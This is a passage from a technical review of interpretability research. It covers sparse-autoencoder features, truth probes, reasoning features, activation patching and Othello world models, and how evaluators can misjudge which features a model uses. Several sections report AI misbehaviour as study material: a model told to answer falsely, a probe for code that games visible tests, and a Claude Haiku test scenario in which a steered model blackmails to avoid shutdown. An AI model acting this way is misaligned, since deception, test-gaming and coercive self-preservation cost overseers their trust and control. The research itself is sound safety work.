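Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial activations whose true features they knew. They scattered 3,200 feature directions through a 100-dimensional space and made about 20 features active at a time, some much more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active units for each input, recovered 43%.

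With the chosen frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. Rarity was not the only reason features were missed, however. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but another design recovered only 3 out of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

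### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 units on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights.

To compare two runs, they paired each unit in one with a unit in the other to maximize the average similarity, first using the encoder's directions and then using the decoder's. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two runs shared 42% of their units. Across nine runs, about 35% of the units in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 units, two runs shared only 30%.

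Overlap between runs fell when the SAEs had more units or more units could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap for smaller SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty on GPT-2. Anthropic also used a sparsity penalty for Claude's dictionaries, so they may be more stable than the ones in this study, but they are also far larger. Adding units to reach rarer concepts may make a dictionary depend more on chance.

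The units that fired most often tended to reappear in every run, and the rarest tended to appear only once. In between, many unmatched units fired more often than units found in all nine runs. Unmatched units could also be interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The unit paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words, so an evaluator with only the second dictionary might not suspect that the first unit could exist.

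These results also complicate comparisons between SAEs trained on different text. Some of the mismatch that Peng and colleagues found after changing the training text may have come from random initialization.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between runs as standard, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. That would help evaluators spot units that depend on chance, but it would not show which of the stable units the model uses. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same result every time, yet its top components left out the hard rule in the small networks.

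### "Red" and "square", or "red square"

In 2025, interpretability researchers debated whether any method based only on activations could identify the features a model computes with. Activations can contain patterns that the model never uses. For example, a model might receive two numbers that, plotted as a pair, always lie on a complicated curve in the training data, but process each number separately. Its activations would still trace the curve, and a researcher might mistake the curve for a feature the model uses.

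Even when the model does use a pattern, an SAE can divide it up in more than one way. Suppose the inputs are red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and the activation for a red square is *r* + *s*, where *r* and *s* are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "red" and "square". An SAE with four units could have one unit for each colour and one for each shape. Two units would then fire at 1 for every input, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. If the SAE instead had one unit for each combination, only one would fire, at √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combinations, much as it favours absorption.

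Yet the model may use colour and shape separately. Suppose two models have identical activations at this layer. In one, the next layer uses colour and shape independently. In the other, the next layer has a unit that responds only when "red" and "square" occur together. The SAE gets the same data from both models, so its training cannot determine which description is right.

Adjusting the sparsity penalty doesn't solve this, and the penalty doesn't always favour combinations. If three colours and three shapes were active at once and every pairing counted, a dictionary of colour-shape combinations would need nine active units, while one with separate colours and shapes would need only six. But the shorter description still describes only the activations, and the next layer may use different features.

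The difference matters for inputs outside the data. A model that uses "red" separately could probably recognise a red triangle, while a model that relies on "red square" and "red circle" might not. An evaluator with only the combined dictionary could not tell which to expect.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that having a separate concept for every pairing of a word with a grammatical role would require far too many concepts. They instead build each pairing from a vector for the word and a vector for its role, such as "chef" and "object". For sentences like "the linguist will see the chef", this formula accounted for over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models. They also used the formula to construct linear probes and SAEs that worked about as well as ordinary ones. A successful probe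 or SAE is therefore compatible with more than one account of how the model organises its concepts.

### Replies to the argument

Several researchers replied that interventions can settle whether a feature matters, because if steering along a direction changes the output as expected, the direction is not just a pattern in the data. The argument's proponents agreed that this is some evidence, but asked how to distinguish the model's own feature from a nearby direction that would have similar effects. Specifying exactly what the model should do after an intervention is also hard. In the example, adding the "red square" direction would make either model act as if it saw a red square.

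Another reply was that the exact units may not matter. A model doesn't think in English, so researchers have to translate its activations anyway. In the example, "red square" and "red circle" together cover every red thing, so one could add up their effects to recover the effect of "red". Knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a great achievement, even without knowing how the model divides them.

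The proponents answered that this defence would work equally well for the raw numbers in an activation. Those numbers contain everything the model's features contain, with no reconstruction error, and one could in principle work out the features from what later layers do with the numbers. The proponents considered working out the features to be the whole task. The other side replied that SAE units have an advantage over the raw numbers, because people can sometimes understand the units.

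Both sides have a point, and for an evaluator the answer depends on which cases matter. The translation is good enough as long as every red thing is a square or a circle, but it doesn't cover a red triangle. The proponents conceded that their examples are not conclusive. Nobody has shown how often large models and their dictionaries divide concepts differently.

### The shapes an SAE can find

The SAE's design also affects the result. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each common design works best for concepts arranged in a particular way. A standard SAE unit fires when *w·h* + *b* is above zero, so it fires on one side of a flat boundary. If a model places "cold", "mild" and "hot" in that order along a straight line, one unit can fire on "hot" alone, or on "mild" and "hot" together, but no single unit can fire only on "mild".

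| SAE design | When a unit fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard form) and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those a flat boundary can separate |
| TopK | When its score is among the *k* highest | Those that differ in angle and need equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE | When the activation is close enough to a stored point, relative to other points | Those separated by distance |

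The researchers tested SpaDE, their own design, against the others on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored units by F1, which is 1 only if a unit fires on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. For a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the rest, SpaDE reached 1, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU units reached at most about 0.5. In another test, five clusters varied along 6 to 126 dimensions each, and the TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

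The differences also appeared in a vision model's activations for ten kinds of image, where SpaDE's units best matched the categories. These scores measure agreement with human categories, which doesn't establish that the model uses them. Hindupur and colleagues don't recommend SpaDE for every use. It can split a concept into overly specific cases, and they tested only concepts that exclude one another. For an evaluator, the results mean that a unit missing from one SAE may appear in a different kind of SAE.

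A flat boundary can isolate "mild" if the model bends the line into an arc, and models seem to arrange some concepts along curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days of the week form a loop, and its activations for colours form a curved surface that varies by hue and lightness. Ages and temperatures also form smooth shapes. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which is good evidence that the model uses these shapes.

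An SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of units that are active all along it, or with many units that each cover a short stretch. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture, in which some units were more specific than necessary and others overlapped. Someone inspecting the units one by one would probably miss that they belonged to a single scale. Steering with one unit can also push the activation off the curve, into a region where the model's activations rarely fall. The researchers could recover some of the shapes by grouping units based on which fired together and which tended not to.

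Curves may also explain part of the disagreement between runs. Three directions spaced 120° apart can rebuild any point on a circle using only non-negative amounts, and so can the same three directions rotated by 60°. But the nearest directions in the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared. This is a reasonable explanation for disagreement about colours or temperatures. It seems less likely to explain disagreement about a unit for Supreme Court citations, which don't obviously lie on a continuous scale.

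### Decomposing the weights

The two models in the red-square example have the same activations but different weights in the next layer, which is why the argument's proponents look to weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces. Each weight matrix becomes a sum

*W* ≈ Σ *U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ

where piece *i* reads the activation along the direction *V*ᵢ and writes its result along *U*ᵢ. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each input. Training then removes the other pieces, wholly or partly, in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and adjusts the pieces so that the output changes little. It also pushes the number of needed pieces down.

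The requirement about combinations discourages arbitrary divisions. Suppose the method split one general operation into hundreds of specialised copies and marked one as needed for each input. The output would look right with the other copies turned off, but turning some of them back on would spoil it, because their effects would add up.

The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that the weight method's count depends more on the model than on the size of the dictionary.

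The method is still far from fully explaining the model. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as needed, its performance fell to the level it had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also found sets of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

Repeated runs did not agree closely either. The directions in one run had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their closest matches in another, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained, like the weight method, to preserve the model's final output scored only 0.44, so the training objective probably accounts for much of the gap. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

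A participant in the 2025 debate had argued that knowing how a network separates A from B helps little with judging safety unless one also knows what A and B are, and that the weights alone don't contain that information. Bushnaq and colleagues get their labels much as SAE researchers do, by giving a language model up to 30 passages in which a piece matters, along with the tokens that tend to go with it. The labels "mammal" and "furry" could therefore again fit equally well.

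## Truth and reasoning features that signal a concept without driving behaviour

A feature's label can be correct even if the model does not act on the concept it names. Researchers have tested whether models act on features for grammar, truth and reasoning, mostly by changing the activations or the text and observing the effects.

### Grammar that a network carries but does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* studied networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained some networks only on sentences with past-tense main verbs, which made tense useless for the task, and others on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences. They then tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% on the past-only version and 82.9% on the ordinary one.

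Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When training began with random embeddings instead, probe accuracy fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two versions. In a simpler test, a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this unneeded information, which suggests that a network retains some of it simply because it has spare capacity.

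Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed information from BERT after it had been trained. BERT is a 2018 language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

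| Property erased from BERT's last layer | Probe accuracy before erasure | Guessing | Word prediction before | After erasure | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

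BERT clearly used part of speech to predict words, but erasing information about phrase boundaries slightly improved its predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasing a property hurt the predictions, though six is a small sample.

The result for phrase boundaries is limited to runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's own training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for erasing random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer in the last one. Erasure can also make a property seem more important than it is, since erasing "mammal" would also erase "furry". To check, they gave BERT the erased property back as a separate input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered for part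 of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, where they had erased 738 of 768 dimensions.

### A truth probe in Gemma 2 9B

Information about truth is more directly relevant to a safety evaluator. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the model from the harmful-intent experiment. They gave the model factual statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it output "True" or "False". Despite this instruction, the probe, a direction in layer 20, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 where guessing would give 0.5.

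The researchers used an SAE with 16,384 features to find out which parts of this direction matter. They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking is by alignment with the probe, |*w·d*ᵢ|, where *w* is the probe's direction and *d*ᵢ is the feature's. The second is by influence on the answer. If *M* is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", and *f*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* fires, the influence is

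*A*ᵢ = E|∂*M*/∂*f*ᵢ|

which is how fast the answer score changes with the feature, averaged over the statements. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features closest to the probe are not among the most influential.

Ablating features from both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features still flipped more answers than probe-only ones, but the gap was smaller (12.2% versus 8.5%).

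A further comparison, with 16 features in every set, changes what the study shows:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's reading | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Most influential on the answer, by the formula | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

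The researchers chose the features in the first row by how strongly each one fires as well as by its alignment. They used no information about the model's answers, yet ablating these features flipped the most answers. Erasing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use this direction, and the paper's title claims more than its result supports. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's weights alone did not identify the important features. An evaluator who ablated the 16 most aligned features and saw few flips might have wrongly concluded that information about truth hardly affects the answers.

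Ranking features by influence alone did no better. The ranking measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. A feature may also hardly fire even though the output is very sensitive to changes in it.

### Why the answers changed to "False"

In a run on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the features pushing the model towards answering "True". Without them, the model is more likely to answer "False", whether or not the statement is true. An answer that changes to "False" therefore follows the instruction to deceive if the statement is true, but is correct if the statement is false.

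The edit therefore did not make the model honest. Its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, because 74 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong and only 16 from wrong to right. The edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", but these counts exaggerate the difference because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. The edit flipped 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" ones.

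The features could be labelled either "this statement is true" or "output the word *True*". The probe's accuracy supports the first label, but we would expect the flips under the second. Asking the model to answer with letters, and changing which letter means "true" between prompts, would help to tell the two apart.

Ablating more of the shared features raised the share of flipped answers to 31% at 96 features, but ablating all 126 lowered it to 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Ablating the full set had a smaller effect than ablating only the top 16.

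These results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. The SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect, with a normalised squared error of 0.21. The researchers also tried the method on a probe in another model, Qwen3-8B, that detects code written to pass only the visible tests. There, the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating SAE features hardly changed the probe's output on the real activations, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from that experiment.

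They left out a second truth probe for Gemma because its most heavily weighted features depended on a training setting. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% across settings, but two versions shared only about 4 of their top 30 features. A probe's high accuracy therefore does not determine which features it relies on, let alone which ones the model uses.

### Reasoning features that respond to phrases

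Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with ordinary text, then picking the SAE features that differ most. But worked solutions also contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let's". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether features chosen this way track the reasoning or the words.

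They begin with a reason to expect the words. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of size 1 and a reasoning component that also has length 1 but is spread over 100 directions, because people can phrase the same argument in many ways. With perpendicular directions of length 1, the best value for each SAE unit under the usual loss is

*z*ᵢ = max(|*h*ᵢ| − *λ*/2, 0)

with the sign of *h*ᵢ restored, where *h*ᵢ is the activation's component along direction *i*. If *λ* is 0.4, the cue survives with a size of 0.8. The reasoning component has entries of only about 0.1 each, and if they are normally distributed, about 95% of them fall below the cut-off of 0.2 and vanish. The SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and about 1% of the reasoning component's. This is a simplified model of an SAE, and nobody knows whether real reasoning is spread out like this, but it does show how a sparsity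 penalty can favour a catchphrase over the argument around it.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the words that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured how much the feature's activity rose. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded. These figures include weak responses, of at least a fifth of a standard deviation, and use each feature's best result from several ways of inserting the words. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, 23 of the 100 features responded strongly to words from mathematical solutions, 22 responded moderately or weakly, and 55 did not respond.

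A feature that ignores single words might still respond to a style, so the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might respond to, then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. Text without reasoning counted against the feature if it raised the activity above half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against it if the activity stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten attempts for each feature. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases like "We are given".

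The insertion test is good evidence that this way of picking features mostly finds ones that respond to wording. The score of 0 out of 248 is less informative, because a search with ten attempts would probably find exceptions to many useful features. Both tests also concern the text the model reads, and don't measure whether the model is itself working something out at that moment. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features, or features that mix reasoning with wording.

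They also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top features, at twice their maximum activity, and describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations. But one of the three caused a large drop in accuracy on graduate-level science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. A feature that tracks phrases can therefore have a large effect on performance when steered this strongly, so a drop in accuracy is not evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

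### Edits that work by an unused route

An edit that produces exactly the expected answer can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined *patching*, in which researchers run a model on two inputs and copy an activation, or its component along one direction, from one run into the other. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its own input:

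*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is zero for every input, so only the third transmits the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and the value for an input of 5 is patched in along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes the third unit. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would produce. The patch achieves this by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, a pathway the network never uses on its own.

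The researchers found something similar in GPT-2. If a text introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary", and it relies on the order in which the names first appeared. The researchers used optimisation to search one part of layer 8 for a direction that carries this order. Patching the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But patching that whole part of the layer slightly increased the preference, and when they dropped the portion of the direction that can't affect the output, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the main stream of activations, which adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it in most cases, and kept nearly all of this effect in the same check.

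Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the optimisation method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part that consistently moves the preference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. In a further experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

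Their main argument is that the check also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they apply it to the third unit, which plainly carries the signal. After they drop the part of the direction that can't reach the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, they leave the remaining direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, so we can't tell from this network whether the check works.

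Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the three units artificial, since describing the hidden layer with rotated axes makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Both teams agree on where GPT-2 stores the order of the names, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the strong result in the main stream and the weak one in layer 8. They disagree about what a successful patch means. It establishes that the direction can control the output, but further evidence, such as the comparison with patching the whole layer, is needed to show whether the model ordinarily controls its output that way.

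### Backup mechanisms

A failed edit is ambiguous as well. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Philosophers call this *preemption*. Something similar happens in GPT-2 in the task with the names. Some of its attention heads, which move information between words, copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads take over when researchers disable them. Someone who disables one head at a time would find the main heads and miss the backups.

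The formulas in Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how much depends on the direction of the test. Suppose that either of two parts is enough for the right answer, which we score as 1. Replacing one part's activation in a normal run changes nothing, since the other part still works, so its effect is 0. Restoring the same part in a run where both had failed raises the score from 0 to 1, so its effect is 1. If both parts are necessary, the results are reversed: removal has an effect of 1 and restoration has an effect of 0. The gap between the two measures is the interaction,

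effect of removal − effect of restoration

which is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each measure. The rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) for a grammar task whose paired prompts differed by one word, but the correlation was 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium. Removing more parts could also do less damage, as with the 126 truth features. Disabling all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced its preference for the right name by 3.68, while disabling just the 26 heads known to perform the task reduced it by about 4.7.

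Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and adding it where it is not. Tiwari and colleagues only removed features, so the 6% for probe-only features could be an underestimate if other features compensated for the loss. Adding the same features to statements on which they are normally inactive would test this. Mueller notes that most contributions in a network add up, and removing one part at a time does reveal those, but nobody knows how often other features can compensate when a truth or deception feature is removed.

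### Predicting effects from weights and connections

Testing every feature by intervention is slow, so several researchers have tried to predict a feature's effect instead. Reading the effect from the weights takes the least computation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's output direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into scores for each possible next token. This gives a list of the tokens the feature promotes, without needing example texts. They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

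About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. The share depends on cut-offs that the researchers chose, but it suggests that many features do something other than promote a recognisable group of words. Liu and Deng also compared pairs of similar features, one that had passed and one that had failed. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the feature that had passed changed the predicted token's score more. This confirms that a feature's list of promoted words describes a real effect, at least on the text where the feature fires most strongly. But the list can be ambiguous. One feature's top tokens include both "trusted" and "distrust", so it probably concerns the topic of trust, and an evaluator could not tell from the list whether the model trusts anything.

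A fixed list also assumes that a feature has the same effect everywhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the output scores. The changes rarely lay along a single direction. They were more orderly for features related to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, though even these features usually had several kinds of effect. They were most scattered for features that help with an operation, such as copying the word that followed a phrase the last time the phrase appeared.

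This makes sense because a copying feature should promote "enlarged" in one text and a different word in the next. The model may rely on the feature every time, but averaging its effects across texts would show almost nothing, and steering with it would not push the output in a consistent direction. Researchers have to work out what to expect in each context before they can say that such a feature changes behaviour "in the expected way". Hoang and colleagues' results come from one layer of one small model.

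A feature's connections to other features provide some of this context. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment at Anthropic with two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote words for green. When the researchers asked a model the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The first activates later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second activates later features for the numerical colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

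They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. On their scale, 0 means that Claude always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activate each feature most, which researchers usually rely on to label features, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promotes lowered the score to 0.446, and adding the later features as well lowered it to 0.355. The improvement is modest and ten groups is a small sample, but the first score suggests that labels based only on examples may not show which features affect the answer.

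Goel and colleagues applied the same idea to features labelled "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, the model learns that someone plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Only one of the candidate features led to later features about acting on desperation, whereas the others led to features about discussing it. The model resorted to blackmail when steered with that feature but not with the others. An evaluator who relied on labels to choose a "desperation" feature to monitor could therefore have picked one that fires when the model discusses desperation but doesn't affect whether it blackmails anyone.

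## Board positions and planetary orbits: readable world states tested on new tasks

A model that has a concept should be able to apply it to tasks other than the one it was trained on. Researchers have tested this with networks trained on the board game Othello and on planetary orbits, where the true state of the board or the solar system is known. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives the current working definition of a *world model* as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data, such as the position on an Othello board. The Othello network has a world model in this sense and uses it to predict moves, but similar networks made poor use of the board when researchers trained them on small new tasks.

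### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a player has to know the discs' current colours to know which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network that predicts sequences learns anything about the process that produces them. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E6, and the network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they picked one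 of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
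| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the caution, about the second row, that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. The untrained network partly addresses this concern, because its activations retain some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong. Training could still have put the moves into a form that made the board easier to compute, so the more important evidence comes from changing the network's internal representation of the board.

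For each test, Li and colleagues chose one square and a new state for it. They then adjusted the activation *h* in small steps,

*h* ← *h* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*h*

where *L* is the probe's error measured against the altered board and *α* sets the size of the step. Networks learn by the same method, except that here the weights stay fixed and the activation changes. The researchers started in a middle layer and repeated the edit in every later one, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's top eight predictions.

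The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards serve the same purpose as the whales in the animal example, since the network could not have learned the answers from games it had seen. An edit can work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use, but such a mechanism would be unlikely to give almost exactly the right moves on impossible boards.

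### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues' linear probes failed, so they concluded that the board representation was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the failure depended on the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A linear probe was 99.6% accurate when classifying squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", but about 75% accurate when classifying them as "black", "white" or "empty".

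Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

*c* = *m* × *t*

A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them. A direction for "mine" gives the right colour when black is about to move and the wrong one when white is, so it is useless for reading colour over a whole game. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply the two. The suspicion about nonlinear probes was therefore partly right, because the network tracked the board but the probe converted "mine" into "black".

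Nanda and colleagues describe this as a case of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Someone who had tried only a linear probe for colour might have concluded that the network hardly tracked the board. Their second example is a hypothetical unit that holds the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call the representation nonlinear, but Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so a network that applied the law might not need the distance itself.

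The new labels also simplified the edit. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations changed a disc's owner and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was as good as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT's predicted moves were often all correct at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. This differs from the order described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions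 at that stage, so the network probably uses the board alongside such shortcuts.

### Scores that need no network

A high probe score is more impressive if the feature is hard to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the Othello board one could predict without working out any changes of colour. A classifier that knew only who had placed each disc, and how long ago, was right about 80% of the squares. Garg calls this the *floor* and measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

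(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The 1 is perfect accuracy, which is possible here because the moves fully determine the board. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes colour changes. The nonlinear probe scored 89% and closed 45% of the gap. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99% and closed 92%. This is good evidence that the network itself works out which discs have changed colour, although a classifier that approximated those changes would raise the floor.

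Garg also tested positions that follow a pass, which are rare. If a player has no legal move, the opponent moves again, but the list of moves does not mark the pass. A network that always alternated the players would then swap "mine" and "yours". Othello-GPT's top prediction was still legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall, so it seems to track whose turn it is.

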